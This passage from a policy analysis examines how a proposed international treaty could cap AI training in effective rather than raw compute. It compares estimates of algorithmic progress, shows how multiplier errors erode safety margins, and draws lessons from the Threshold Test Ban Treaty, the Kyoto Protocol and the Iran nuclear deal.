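A treaty needs to account for both rates because the downloadable models already above MIRI's cap could serve as teachers after it takes effect, so catching up with them might remain fast. But if no existing model has dangerous capabilities, developers trying to reach those capabilities would have no teacher at that level. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't give them access to higher ones. In that case, the raw margin below a danger level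 that no model has reached would probably shrink more slowly than 16- or 60-fold a year, unless existing models are already as close to danger as MIRI fears.

The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites mixes different quantities. The lower end comes from models' loss before post-training, while the upper end matches Scher's rate for catching up, which was measured on benchmarks where post-training also raises scores.

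### What the estimates leave out

One estimate in the table, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is cited from Epoch AI's survey of the field. Another is the personal judgement of Epoch AI's Anson Ho, a lead author on both the 2024 trend study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Tenfold raw margin lasts | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 5.1 years | All post-training; synthetic data |
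| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 3.1 years | All post-training; better data |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years | All post-training; differences between developers |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | 2.1 years | Much of post-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years | Much of post-training; distilled models |
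| Epoch AI's Anson Ho | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year | None intended, but a personal guess |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher's overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months | Compute for post-training and for longer reasoning |

The ranges are not comparable. Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation of the random variation in their experiment. The range for Gundlach's paper spreads the totals from its sensitivity test, 485 and 35,860, over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Ho's and Scher's ranges are 80% intervals for what they personally believe. A treaty drafter should not be reassured by the precision of the narrowest range in the table, because it comes from an experiment that provides no evidence about reinforcement learning or runs above 10^19 FLOP.

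Post-training causes two errors. Estimates based on pre-training loss miss its benefits, so their rates are too low. Estimates based on benchmark scores include many of the benefits but usually omit the compute used for post-training, because developers rarely publish it. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training and an analyst counted only the pre-training compute, the multiplier would be twice as high as it should be. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the data, though Grok 4 is an exception. The error will grow if developers shift more compute to reinforcement learning. Omitting post-training compute also makes these estimates unsuitable for the model clause, which counts post-training operations against the limit.

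Ho found only one estimate of a trend in post-training alone, a threefold yearly gain stated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning. Multiplying it by the threefold gain from pre-training gives nine, close to Ho's guess of ten, but the experiments above show why a drafter should distrust a figure obtained by multiplying the two gains.

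Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho admits that their designs don't look different enough to explain this. Better data, distillation and gains that grow with scale might account for the rest, but Ho is unsure whether they are enough. Epoch AI gets a lower figure, two- to fivefold a year, from a direct comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

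Figures from companies may also include gains from using hardware better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and he included better ways of running a model on the same hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this probably leads to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. The training run still takes the same number of operations, so a treaty should give that work a multiplier of one.

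Prices for using AI models are also a poor substitute for a training multiplier, because they can fall while the compute needed for training rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites a rule of thumb that ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. The paper also lists an estimate that the price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That rate is close to the threefold estimate for pre-training, but some of the fall in price may come from longer training.

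Trends can help drafters judge how quickly a cap set in raw operations would lose its margin, though the estimates in the table range from nine months to five years. Trends cannot provide the multiplier for a particular developer's recipe, because they average over many recipes. To measure that multiplier, the technical body would have to train the whole recipe at several budgets and count every operation that the clause lists. It would also have to develop much of the method for reinforcement learning on its own, because both Gundlach's team and Patel and Han left that stage out. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

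## Turning an effective-compute margin into a limit on operations

A developer planning a training run needs to know how many operations it may use. Two divisions give the answer. The danger level divided by the safety margin is the effective cap, and the effective cap divided by the recipe's multiplier is the limit on raw operations:

limit = danger level / (margin × multiplier)

Suppose the parties place the danger level at 10^26 FLOP under the reference recipe and agree on a tenfold margin. The effective cap is then 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in the model clause. On the day of signing, a developer with the reference recipe may use all 10^25 operations. If recipes improve by a factor of g each year, the multiplier after two years is g². The table uses four values of g from the previous section.

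| Yearly gain | Multiplier after two years | Limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.5 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The highest limit is about forty times the lowest. This spread is four times the size of the margin, though much smaller than the thousandfold spread between the bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

### What a wrong multiplier does to the margin

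If the treaty's technical body assumes a multiplier that differs from the true one, developers' actual margin is the agreed margin times the assumed multiplier divided by the true one. The next table applies this to the example. Its bottom row shows a treaty with a raw cap of 10^25 FLOP, which is equivalent to assuming a multiplier of one forever.

| Yearly gain the body assumes | Margin if the true gain is 1.57 | If it is 3 | If it is 6 | If it is 10 |
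|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 406 | 111 | 28 | 10 |
| 6 | 146 | 40 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 37 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.57 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| None (raw cap) | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Any number below one means a developer can legally reach the danger level. If the body assumes 1.57 and the true value is 10, a permitted run can produce a model that the reference recipe would need 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP to match, which is four times the danger level. Numbers far above ten mean the treaty bans runs that nobody intended to ban.

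Using effective compute instead of raw compute moves the uncertainty about algorithmic progress from the choice of cap to the choice of multiplier. That uncertainty also grows over time. If two estimates put the yearly gain at g₁ and a larger g₂, the multipliers they imply diverge by a factor of g₂/g₁ each year, so they differ by more than a margin of M after log M / log(g₂/g₁) years. For a tenfold margin, that takes 15 months if the estimates are 1.57 and 10, and 3.3 years if they are 3 and 6.

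In every column, the raw cap in the bottom row leaves the thinnest margin. Even dividing by a multiplier that is too low brings the margin closer to ten than not dividing at all. If the body knows the multiplier, the margin stays at ten however algorithms change, and every year the cap permits models as good as the reference recipe can produce with 10^25 FLOP.

### Which of the rates are comparable

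Part of the fortyfold spread comes from differences in what the four rates measure. The gains of 1.57 and 3 are the most comparable, because both cover pre-training with better data and leave out post-training. The 1.57 is lower partly because Patel and Han used one tokenizer for every recipe, so a better tokenizer could not count as a gain. They also suspect that their small runs missed gains from techniques that matter most with long texts.

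Another difference, which matters more for a treaty, is that Patel and Han compared recipes at the same compute, while the higher rates rest mostly on released models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If Forethought's argument about scale-dependent gains is right, part of each higher rate would therefore disappear under a cap.

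The sixfold rate includes many gains from post-training but little of the compute used for it. Only the tenfold rate, a guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is meant to count all training compute, as the model clause does. This guess isn't independent of the threefold and sixfold estimates, because Ho helped produce both and took them into account.

A drafter therefore shouldn't treat the four rates as repeated measurements of one quantity. But even with a single definition, the spread would not fall below the margin. The method behind the sixfold rate gave a fourfold yearly gain with one family of Meta's models and a twentyfold gain with another. Over two years, these compound to 16 and 400, which differ by a factor of 25. Ho's 80% interval for the yearly gain, from 2 to 50, is much wider still.

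### How a tenfold margin becomes 24-fold

The example so far uses the same multiplier at the cap and at the danger level, which is right only if the two recipes' scaling lines are parallel. If the new recipe's line is steeper, its multiplier is larger at the danger level, so fewer extra operations separate a permitted run from a dangerous one.

The curves that Gundlach's team fitted to a modern transformer and an LSTM show how large the effect can be. Let T be the transformer's compute and S the compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. The fitted exponents make S proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. The curves' coefficients affect only the constant of proportionality, which cancels when we compare two runs. If one transformer run uses ten times as many operations as another, the LSTM would need about 24 times as many (10^1.39) to get the same reduction in loss.

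Two delegations could therefore report margins of 10 and 24 for the same cap and danger level, and both would be correct.

Suppose that a new recipe has a multiplier of 9 at the effective cap of 10^25 FLOP and that its line is steeper than the reference recipe's by the same proportion. Its limit is 1.1 × 10^24 operations. At the danger level of 10^26 effective FLOP, its multiplier has risen to about 17, so it reaches that level with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The treaty's tenfold margin in effective compute is therefore only a 5.2-fold margin in operations for this developer.

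The figure of 24 is much less uncertain than any estimate of the LSTM's multiplier at the cap. If the gap between the exponents is wrong by 25%, with the transformer's exponent held fixed, the 24 becomes 18 or 34. The same error spread the paper's estimate of total progress over a 74-fold range. The 24 depends only on the two slopes, although it assumes both lines stay straight up to the danger level. If the reference is a 2017 transformer, whose exponent is 0.089, a tenfold margin in modern operations becomes 11-fold, a difference that hardly matters.

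Current recipes fall between these cases. The slopes of mixture-of-experts recipes would be a real problem for a treaty with a dense reference, and one study that Forethought cites puts these recipes' saving at twentyfold by 10^20 FLOP. Filtered data may have the opposite problem, a multiplier that shrinks as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, as Forethought reports it, finds that filtering helps small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A recipe that relies on filtering could then have a large multiplier in small tests and a multiplier near 1 at the cap, so an inspector who trusted the small tests would set the recipe's limit too low.

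The right unit for the margin depends on the error it guards against. Part of the margin covers operations that a developer hides or miscounts, and those are operations of the developer's own recipe. A tenfold margin in LSTM units would cover only a fivefold overrun by a developer using a transformer. Another part covers a wrong estimate of the danger level. The parties state that level in reference operations, so here they want a tenfold margin in reference units. To get at least tenfold protection against each error, they would have to set the cap 24 times below the danger level if the slopes differed this much. With a recent reference recipe, they could probably ignore the difference in slopes at first, but they should check the slopes again whenever a new architecture appears.

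### Choosing a value from the range

When nobody has measured a developer's recipe, the technical body must choose a multiplier from a wide range. The treaty should say how to choose it, because otherwise the parties will argue over each recipe.

The range is so wide that the obvious choice, a central value, depends heavily on how it is calculated. Averaging the four multipliers in the first table gives 37 and a limit of 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Averaging the four limits gives 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much. The geometric mean gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If a treaty specified only "the average estimate", parties could dispute the limit by a factor of five, half the size of the margin. The median of one agreed probability distribution would be better because it picks out the same case whether the body works in multipliers or in limits.

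A central value is too low about half the time, and the margin has to absorb the difference. Ho's beliefs give a rough idea of how often the margin would be too small. The 80% interval from 2 to 50 is symmetric around 10 on a logarithmic scale, so a lognormal distribution fits it. Suppose also that the yearly gain stays constant. If the body always uses the median, the true multiplier has a 3% chance of being more than ten times the assumed one after one year, 18% after two and 27% after three. An error that large uses up the whole margin. This calculation assumes that the parties know the danger level exactly, which they don't. Ho also says the guess might differ on another day.

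A cautious body could instead use the upper end of the range, fifty-fold a year, which gives a multiplier of 2,500 after two years and a limit of 4 × 10^21 FLOP. At about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would then ban training runs costing more than about $4,000. If the true yearly gain were threefold, the limit would be nearly 280 times lower than the parties intended.

That choice also counts the same caution twice if the tenfold margin was already meant to cover errors in the multiplier. A better rule would state the risk the parties accept and use the whole margin to meet it. For a 5% chance of permitting a dangerous run after two years, Ho's distribution requires a multiplier of about 620 and a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is four times looser than the limit from the upper end. Because this uses the whole margin on errors in the multiplier, parties that also want protection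 against errors in the danger level need a second margin. They should state the two margins separately so that other governments can tell which guess each number reflects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for erring on the strict side. It compares setting the cap to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. If too strict a cap means losing some useful models and too loose a cap may mean losing everything, the case for a high multiplier is strong. The strength of that case depends on what the cap is for. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and hopes that the danger level lies above the best existing models. It notes that someone worried about job losses might want no model to be better than those that existed before the treaty, in which case even a slightly low multiplier would defeat the purpose.

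A stricter limit is also harder to enforce, because an unmonitored cluster can reach it sooner. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored has about the power of sixteen H100 chips. It would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, 73 days to reach a limit of 10^23, and only 12 days to reach a limit of 1.6 × 10^22. Barnett points out that better algorithms also bring dangerous training within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and converting the limit does not prevent that.

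### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

The third option keeps the range and makes its strict end the default. An unmeasured recipe gets the limit for a high multiplier, and a developer that wants a higher limit has to submit the recipe for testing. This bans harmless work only until someone tests the recipe, and it puts the burden of the uncertainty on the developer, which is best able to reduce it.

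The test could work upwards from a small run. The technical body uses the recipe to train a model with 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $1,000, and compares it with the stored reference model. If the new model scores lower, the body doubles the compute and trains again, until a model scores at least as high as the reference model. The developer's limit is the compute used in the largest run that scored lower.

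Only the first step relies on a guess about the multiplier. Each later run uses twice the compute of a run that fell short of the cap. If the scaling lines are parallel, it can therefore exceed the cap by at most a factor of two, which is a fifth of the danger level. If the lines differ in slope as much as the transformer's and the LSTM's do, it could exceed the cap by a factor of 2.6. The treaty would have to exempt the final run from the cap and require the body to secure or delete the resulting model.

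For a recipe whose true limit is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the body would need thirteen runs and about 8 × 10^24 operations. This would cost roughly $8 million, slightly less than training the reference model in this example. The developer would get a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the true value, so the margin would be about twenty instead of ten. That is a very good result compared with a fortyfold disagreement, but only large developers could afford it. The procedure also has every weakness of the benchmark, since a recipe that scores poorly on the tests but does well at something dangerous would keep passing as the runs got larger.

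Poor tuning could also make the test result misleading. A recipe may fall short of the reference model because its settings are bad, and its developer would benefit from leaving them bad until the test was over. Even honest researchers make this mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of SGD, an older and simpler optimizer that researchers long considered inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. A later study found only a small difference once the settings were right. In the paper's own experiments, transformers trained with SGD could hardly be scaled up when each step used more than 128 text sequences. The higher limit should therefore apply only to the exact settings that the body tested, and a developer that changes them should return to the default limit until the body has tested the new ones.

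## Whether states could agree on the unit

Engineers who disagree over a multiplier can settle the matter with more training runs. Agreement between governments is harder to reach, because the choice of unit determines how much of the leading state's advantage a treaty preserves.

### Who gains from each kind of cap

Take two states under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. State A's best recipe has a multiplier of 1, and state B's has a multiplier of 4.

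| Type of cap | Operations A may use | Operations B may use | Effective compute of A's best legal model | Effective compute of B's best legal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effective cap | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Equal raw cap | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

A cap on effective compute lets state A use four times as many operations as state B, which makes their best legal models equally good. A cap on raw compute preserves B's lead, and its safety margin is only a factor of 2.5 if danger begins at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

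B would keep some advantages under a cap on effective compute. The cap limits each model, not a country's total compute, so B could train four times as many models as A with the same chips, or use the spare chips for research and serving customers. Both states would also keep the models they trained before the treaty.

A's larger allowance gives it less of an advantage than it appears to, because no legal model may outperform the reference model on the agreed tests. A's extra operations can only add abilities that the tests omit or underweight. A delegation that wants a high limit therefore has reason to ask for tests on which its own recipes do badly. Suppose B's multiplier of 4 is the geometric mean of 2 on mathematics and 8 on programming. If mathematics gets three-quarters of the weight, B's multiplier falls to 2.8 and its limit rises to 3.5 × 10^23 operations. If programming gets three-quarters,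 the multiplier rises to 5.7 and the limit falls to 1.8 × 10^23. Both weightings are easy to defend in public, so neither delegation would have to admit why it prefers one. The delegations could also disagree about the language of the tests, since a recipe with a lot of Chinese training text will probably do better on questions in Chinese.

The reference recipe matters less for this division, because changing it usually moves both states' limits in the same proportion. Still, a state whose developers wrote the recipe would know its flaws and have years of practice in tuning it. A recipe from a third country, such as the one for Switzerland's Apertus model, would give neither state that advantage.

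The parties would also disagree about how often to remeasure the multipliers, because improvements don't count toward the cap until the next measurement. The state that expects to improve fastest gains most from a long interval, and this may well be the state that is behind, since catching up is easier than leading. If A's recipes improve fourfold in a year and B's twofold, with no new measurement, A's best legal model rises to 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and B's to 2 × 10^24, so A overtakes B without breaking a rule.

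A government should therefore prefer a raw cap if it is confident of staying ahead in algorithms, and an effective cap if it expects to stay behind. If it does not know who will lead in three years, it has some reason to choose the effective cap as insurance.

### Which state is the United States?

The evidence doesn't settle whether the United States would be state B. A lead in finished models can come from better recipes or from more compute, and the multiplier measures only the recipes. Leading American companies publish neither their recipes nor their training compute. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, but Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures. If a Chinese model matches an American one with much less training compute, the Chinese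 recipe has the higher multiplier. An equal effective cap would then allow American developers more training compute.

The American advantage in chips would hardly affect a single training run under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. About 1,000 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in 12 days. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there have been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. But AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports of orders for more than two million. A tiny fraction of that number would be enough for a run at the cap. The chip gap would have more effect on how many models each country could train and how many customers it could serve.

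If the cap were much higher, access to hardware would again determine who could use the full allowance. Two of the published proposals allow 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size would occupy those 1,000 chips for more than thirty years.

### Distillation

Part of the uncertainty about Chinese multipliers comes from distillation. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Other researchers used GPT-4o to write plans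 for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on them.

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

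A treaty that measures whole recipes would not have to decide who is right. Suppose a Chinese recipe has a multiplier of 2 without an American teacher and 6 with one. Under a raw cap of 10^24 FLOP, distillation raises the effective compute of the best legal model from 2 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24. Under an effective cap of 10^24, distillation instead lowers the developer's limit from 5 × 10^23 operations to 1.7 × 10^23, and the best legal model is no better than before.

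The unit could therefore ease the dispute somewhat, because distillation would no longer help a rival get past the cap. Chinese officials might object that the treaty penalizes a lawful technique, but Chinese developers would lose only operations that they no longer need to reach the same performance. The officials would have a much stronger objection if the treaty counted the teacher's training, which the model clause leaves out. The complaint about intellectual property would remain in either case, and a developer might hesitate to submit a recipe that showed whose outputs it had used.

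### What officials and analysts have said about limits

Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently supports a cap, whatever the unit. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for a global slowdown, President Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins," as Castillo and Chan report. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits.

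The agreements between the United States and China are much narrower. At their September summit, the two governments decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in major military actions. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

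Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods fall far short of a cap, but they are the most useful item for a drafter because no one can calculate a multiplier without them.

Analysts mostly doubt that China would accept a binding limit soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the 2024 agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands is a poor template, because a safety agreement would probably constrain China's AI development. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing about the long American and Soviet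 effort to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and hearing in reply that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. If American training recipes are better, an equal cap on raw compute would, by their account, be a deal China would refuse. An equal cap on effective compute would meet that objection, but the United States would give up a lead that Bessent says it needs. If Chinese recipes are better, the two governments' interests in the unit reverse. Neither government knows enough about the other's recipes to be sure whose are better.

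Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Beijing may reconsider its position once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. They also point out that even the American companies calling for a slower pace have not agreed whether to define it by capabilities, compute allocation or something else. Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that, instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit, the American and Chinese governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on the development steps that each would then slow or pause. That approach needs no conversion factor, but someone would still have to decide when a sign had appeared.

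### Kilotons: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

States have agreed on disputed conversion factors before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons. Neither side could observe the other's yields directly. Seismologists measured the magnitude of the shock and converted it to kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, one later fit was

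magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which gives about 6.2 for a test at the limit. The arithmetic resembles the conversion of a benchmark score into compute, and by coincidence even the slope is the same as the one for MMLU-Pro.

American seismologists knew the yields of explosions in Nevada, but a formula fitted to those explosions overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. *ISC origin times for announced and presumed underground nuclear explosions* attributes the difference mostly to the upper mantle under the western United States, which weakens seismic waves more than the mantle under the Soviet test sites, so the same explosion registers a smaller magnitude in Nevada. If the difference is 0.35 magnitude units, a typical estimate, an analyst who ignores it will estimate a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons at about 420. Even two parts of the Semipalatinsk site needed slightly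 different corrections.

The drafters had anticipated this, and the treaty's original protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an official American explanation, says that these "calibration tests" would link stated yields to the seismic signals. But the exchange had to wait for ratification, and until then both countries only pledged to respect the limit.

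In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. It also said its seismic estimates could be off by a factor of two, so a test it put at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. It wanted better verification before ratifying the treaty, but the treaty provided the calibration data only after ratification. Many seismologists thought the accusation came from a poor correction for geology, and in 1986 the CIA reportedly lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20%.

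Joint measurements ended the deadlock. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while a team from the other country measured the yield. Besides using seismometers, the teams lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive and calculated the yield from how fast the expanding shock wave crushed and shortened it. This method did not depend on distant geology. In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of some past tests, which fitted the formula for the site well.

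The two governments signed a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provided for both seismic monitoring and the cable method for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

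Both sides could accept the correction because they could check it against a more direct measurement and an honest correction did not disadvantage a compliant state. They had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and not count as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) argues that calling any treaty verifiable involves a political judgement about acceptable risk as well as the science.

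Effective compute cannot be measured directly, as the yield of a nuclear test could be with the cable. An explosion has a true yield, which better instruments can estimate more closely, but a training recipe's multiplier can be 9 on one set of tests and 67 on another, and no measurement can show which is correct. A correction for the rock under a test site also lasts, because the rock stays the same from year to year, while training recipes change. Finally, a correct multiplier reduces how much a developer is allowed to train, whereas a correct yield estimate did not reduce what the Soviet Union was allowed to test.

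Two governments could still copy the joint experiment, preferably before they negotiate a cap. Each would choose one outdated recipe that its developers had already published in full. Teams from both countries would train both recipes and a neutral reference at several budgets up to 10^22 FLOP, then compare the multipliers they measured. The largest runs would cost about $10,000 each, which is very little by the standards of arms control. The experiment would show how much of a disagreement comes from tuning and how much from the choice of tests, without exposing either country's current methods.

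### Methane: the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialized countries' combined emissions of six greenhouse gases, so its drafters needed to express a tonne of methane in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Measurement alone could not settle the conversion. The drafters used global warming potentials, which compare how much warming a tonne of each gas causes over a chosen period.

The answer depends on the period because methane leaves the atmosphere much sooner than carbon dioxide. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate science for governments, had published these values:

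| Gas | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methane | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Nitrous oxide | 280 | 310 | 170 |

Methane's weight varies almost ninefold across the table. Scientists can calculate the weight for each period, but governments have to decide how much they care about the year 2100. Likewise, the parties to a compute cap would have to decide how much weight to put on programming, because no experiment can settle that. The parties to the protocol chose 100 years and used the IPCC's numbers, although the IPCC put the typical uncertainty in those numbers at 35% in either direction.

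Article 5 of the protocol allowed the parties to revise the weights, but only for commitment periods adopted after the revision. Methane therefore counted as 21 throughout the first period, from 2008 to 2012, and the parties moved to 25 for the second, which began in 2013. A government could plan for five years without worrying that new research would put it in breach.

The weights were also less contentious because each country's target was a percentage of its own past emissions, and the same weights applied to past and current emissions. For example, a country might have emitted 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million of methane in its base year, with a target of not exceeding that level. Its limit is 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if methane counts as 21, and 75 million if it counts as 25. If its emissions don't change, it complies in both cases. The weight affects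 compliance only if the mix of gases changes. If carbon dioxide falls to 45.5 million tonnes and methane rises to 1.2 million, the country complies with a weight of 21, at 70.7 million tonnes, but misses its target with a weight of 25, at 75.5 million.

Most of the bargaining was therefore about which gases to cover and which countries had to cut emissions, rather than the unit. The European Union and Japan wanted to cover three gases at first, while the United States wanted six. The strongest American objection was that developing countries, including China, had no binding limits. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound only industrialized countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

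Greenhouse-gas weights most resemble effective compute in that both depend on choosing a convention. They differ in several other ways. A tonne of methane has the same effect whoever emits it, so one short table of weights served every country, and no government could change a weight by its own behaviour. An effective-compute multiplier applies to one developer's training recipe, and that developer can influence the measurement.

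Fixing multipliers for five years would also be dangerous. Methane's weight rose by only 19% between the Kyoto Protocol's two commitment periods, whereas training recipes that improve threefold a year would gain 243-fold in five years, more than twenty times a tenfold margin. The parties could instead fix the reference model, the tests and the weight given to each test for five years, while the technical body kept measuring new recipes. Governments would then know the rules in advance but not their developers' future limits.

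The percentage targets are no better as a precedent. If each state's limit were a fraction of the effective compute of its own best model at signing, an error in the unit would partly cancel out, as it did for methane. But the state with the better model would keep its lead while the treaty lasted, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

### Centrifuges: the Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked out its limits using breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This quantity was disputed, and they left it out of the text. The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year and estimated that Iran's was then two to three months.

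The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set no breakout time. For ten years, it limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium.

A rough calculation gives a result close to the target. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment work, if Iran starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. Using the permitted stockpile reduces this to about 4,400. If an IR-1 provides 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them provide about 4,550, so the work takes just under a year. A higher assumed output per machine shortens that time proportionally,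 and other analysts made different assumptions.

Separative work closely resembles effective compute, since it multiplies the number of machines by how good each one is. The negotiators knew the unit well. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said publicly in 2014 that the country would eventually need 190,000 separative work units, and that the other side wanted it to accept 10,000. But the final deal limited the number of machines of a named type instead. Such a limit works only if the machines stay the same. Iran's newer IR-2m centrifuge could do about five times as much work as an IR-1, and 5,060 of them would have cut the breakout time to under three months. The deal put the installed IR-2m machines into monitored storage and tightly restricted research on better ones, so nobody had to agree on a multiplier between machine types.

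Leaving breakout time out of the text also helped both governments politically. American officials could defend the deal to Congress as a one-year barrier, and Iranian officials, who denied wanting a bomb, did not have to sign a document about how close they were to one. Vaguer wording elsewhere in the deal caused more trouble. The text estimated Iran's needs for heavy water, which some reactors use, at 130 tonnes. Iran's stock slightly exceeded that figure twice in 2016, and Iranian officials treated it as an estimate, not a ceiling. The United States left the deal in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with counting centrifuges, including the deal's expiry dates and Iran's missile programme.

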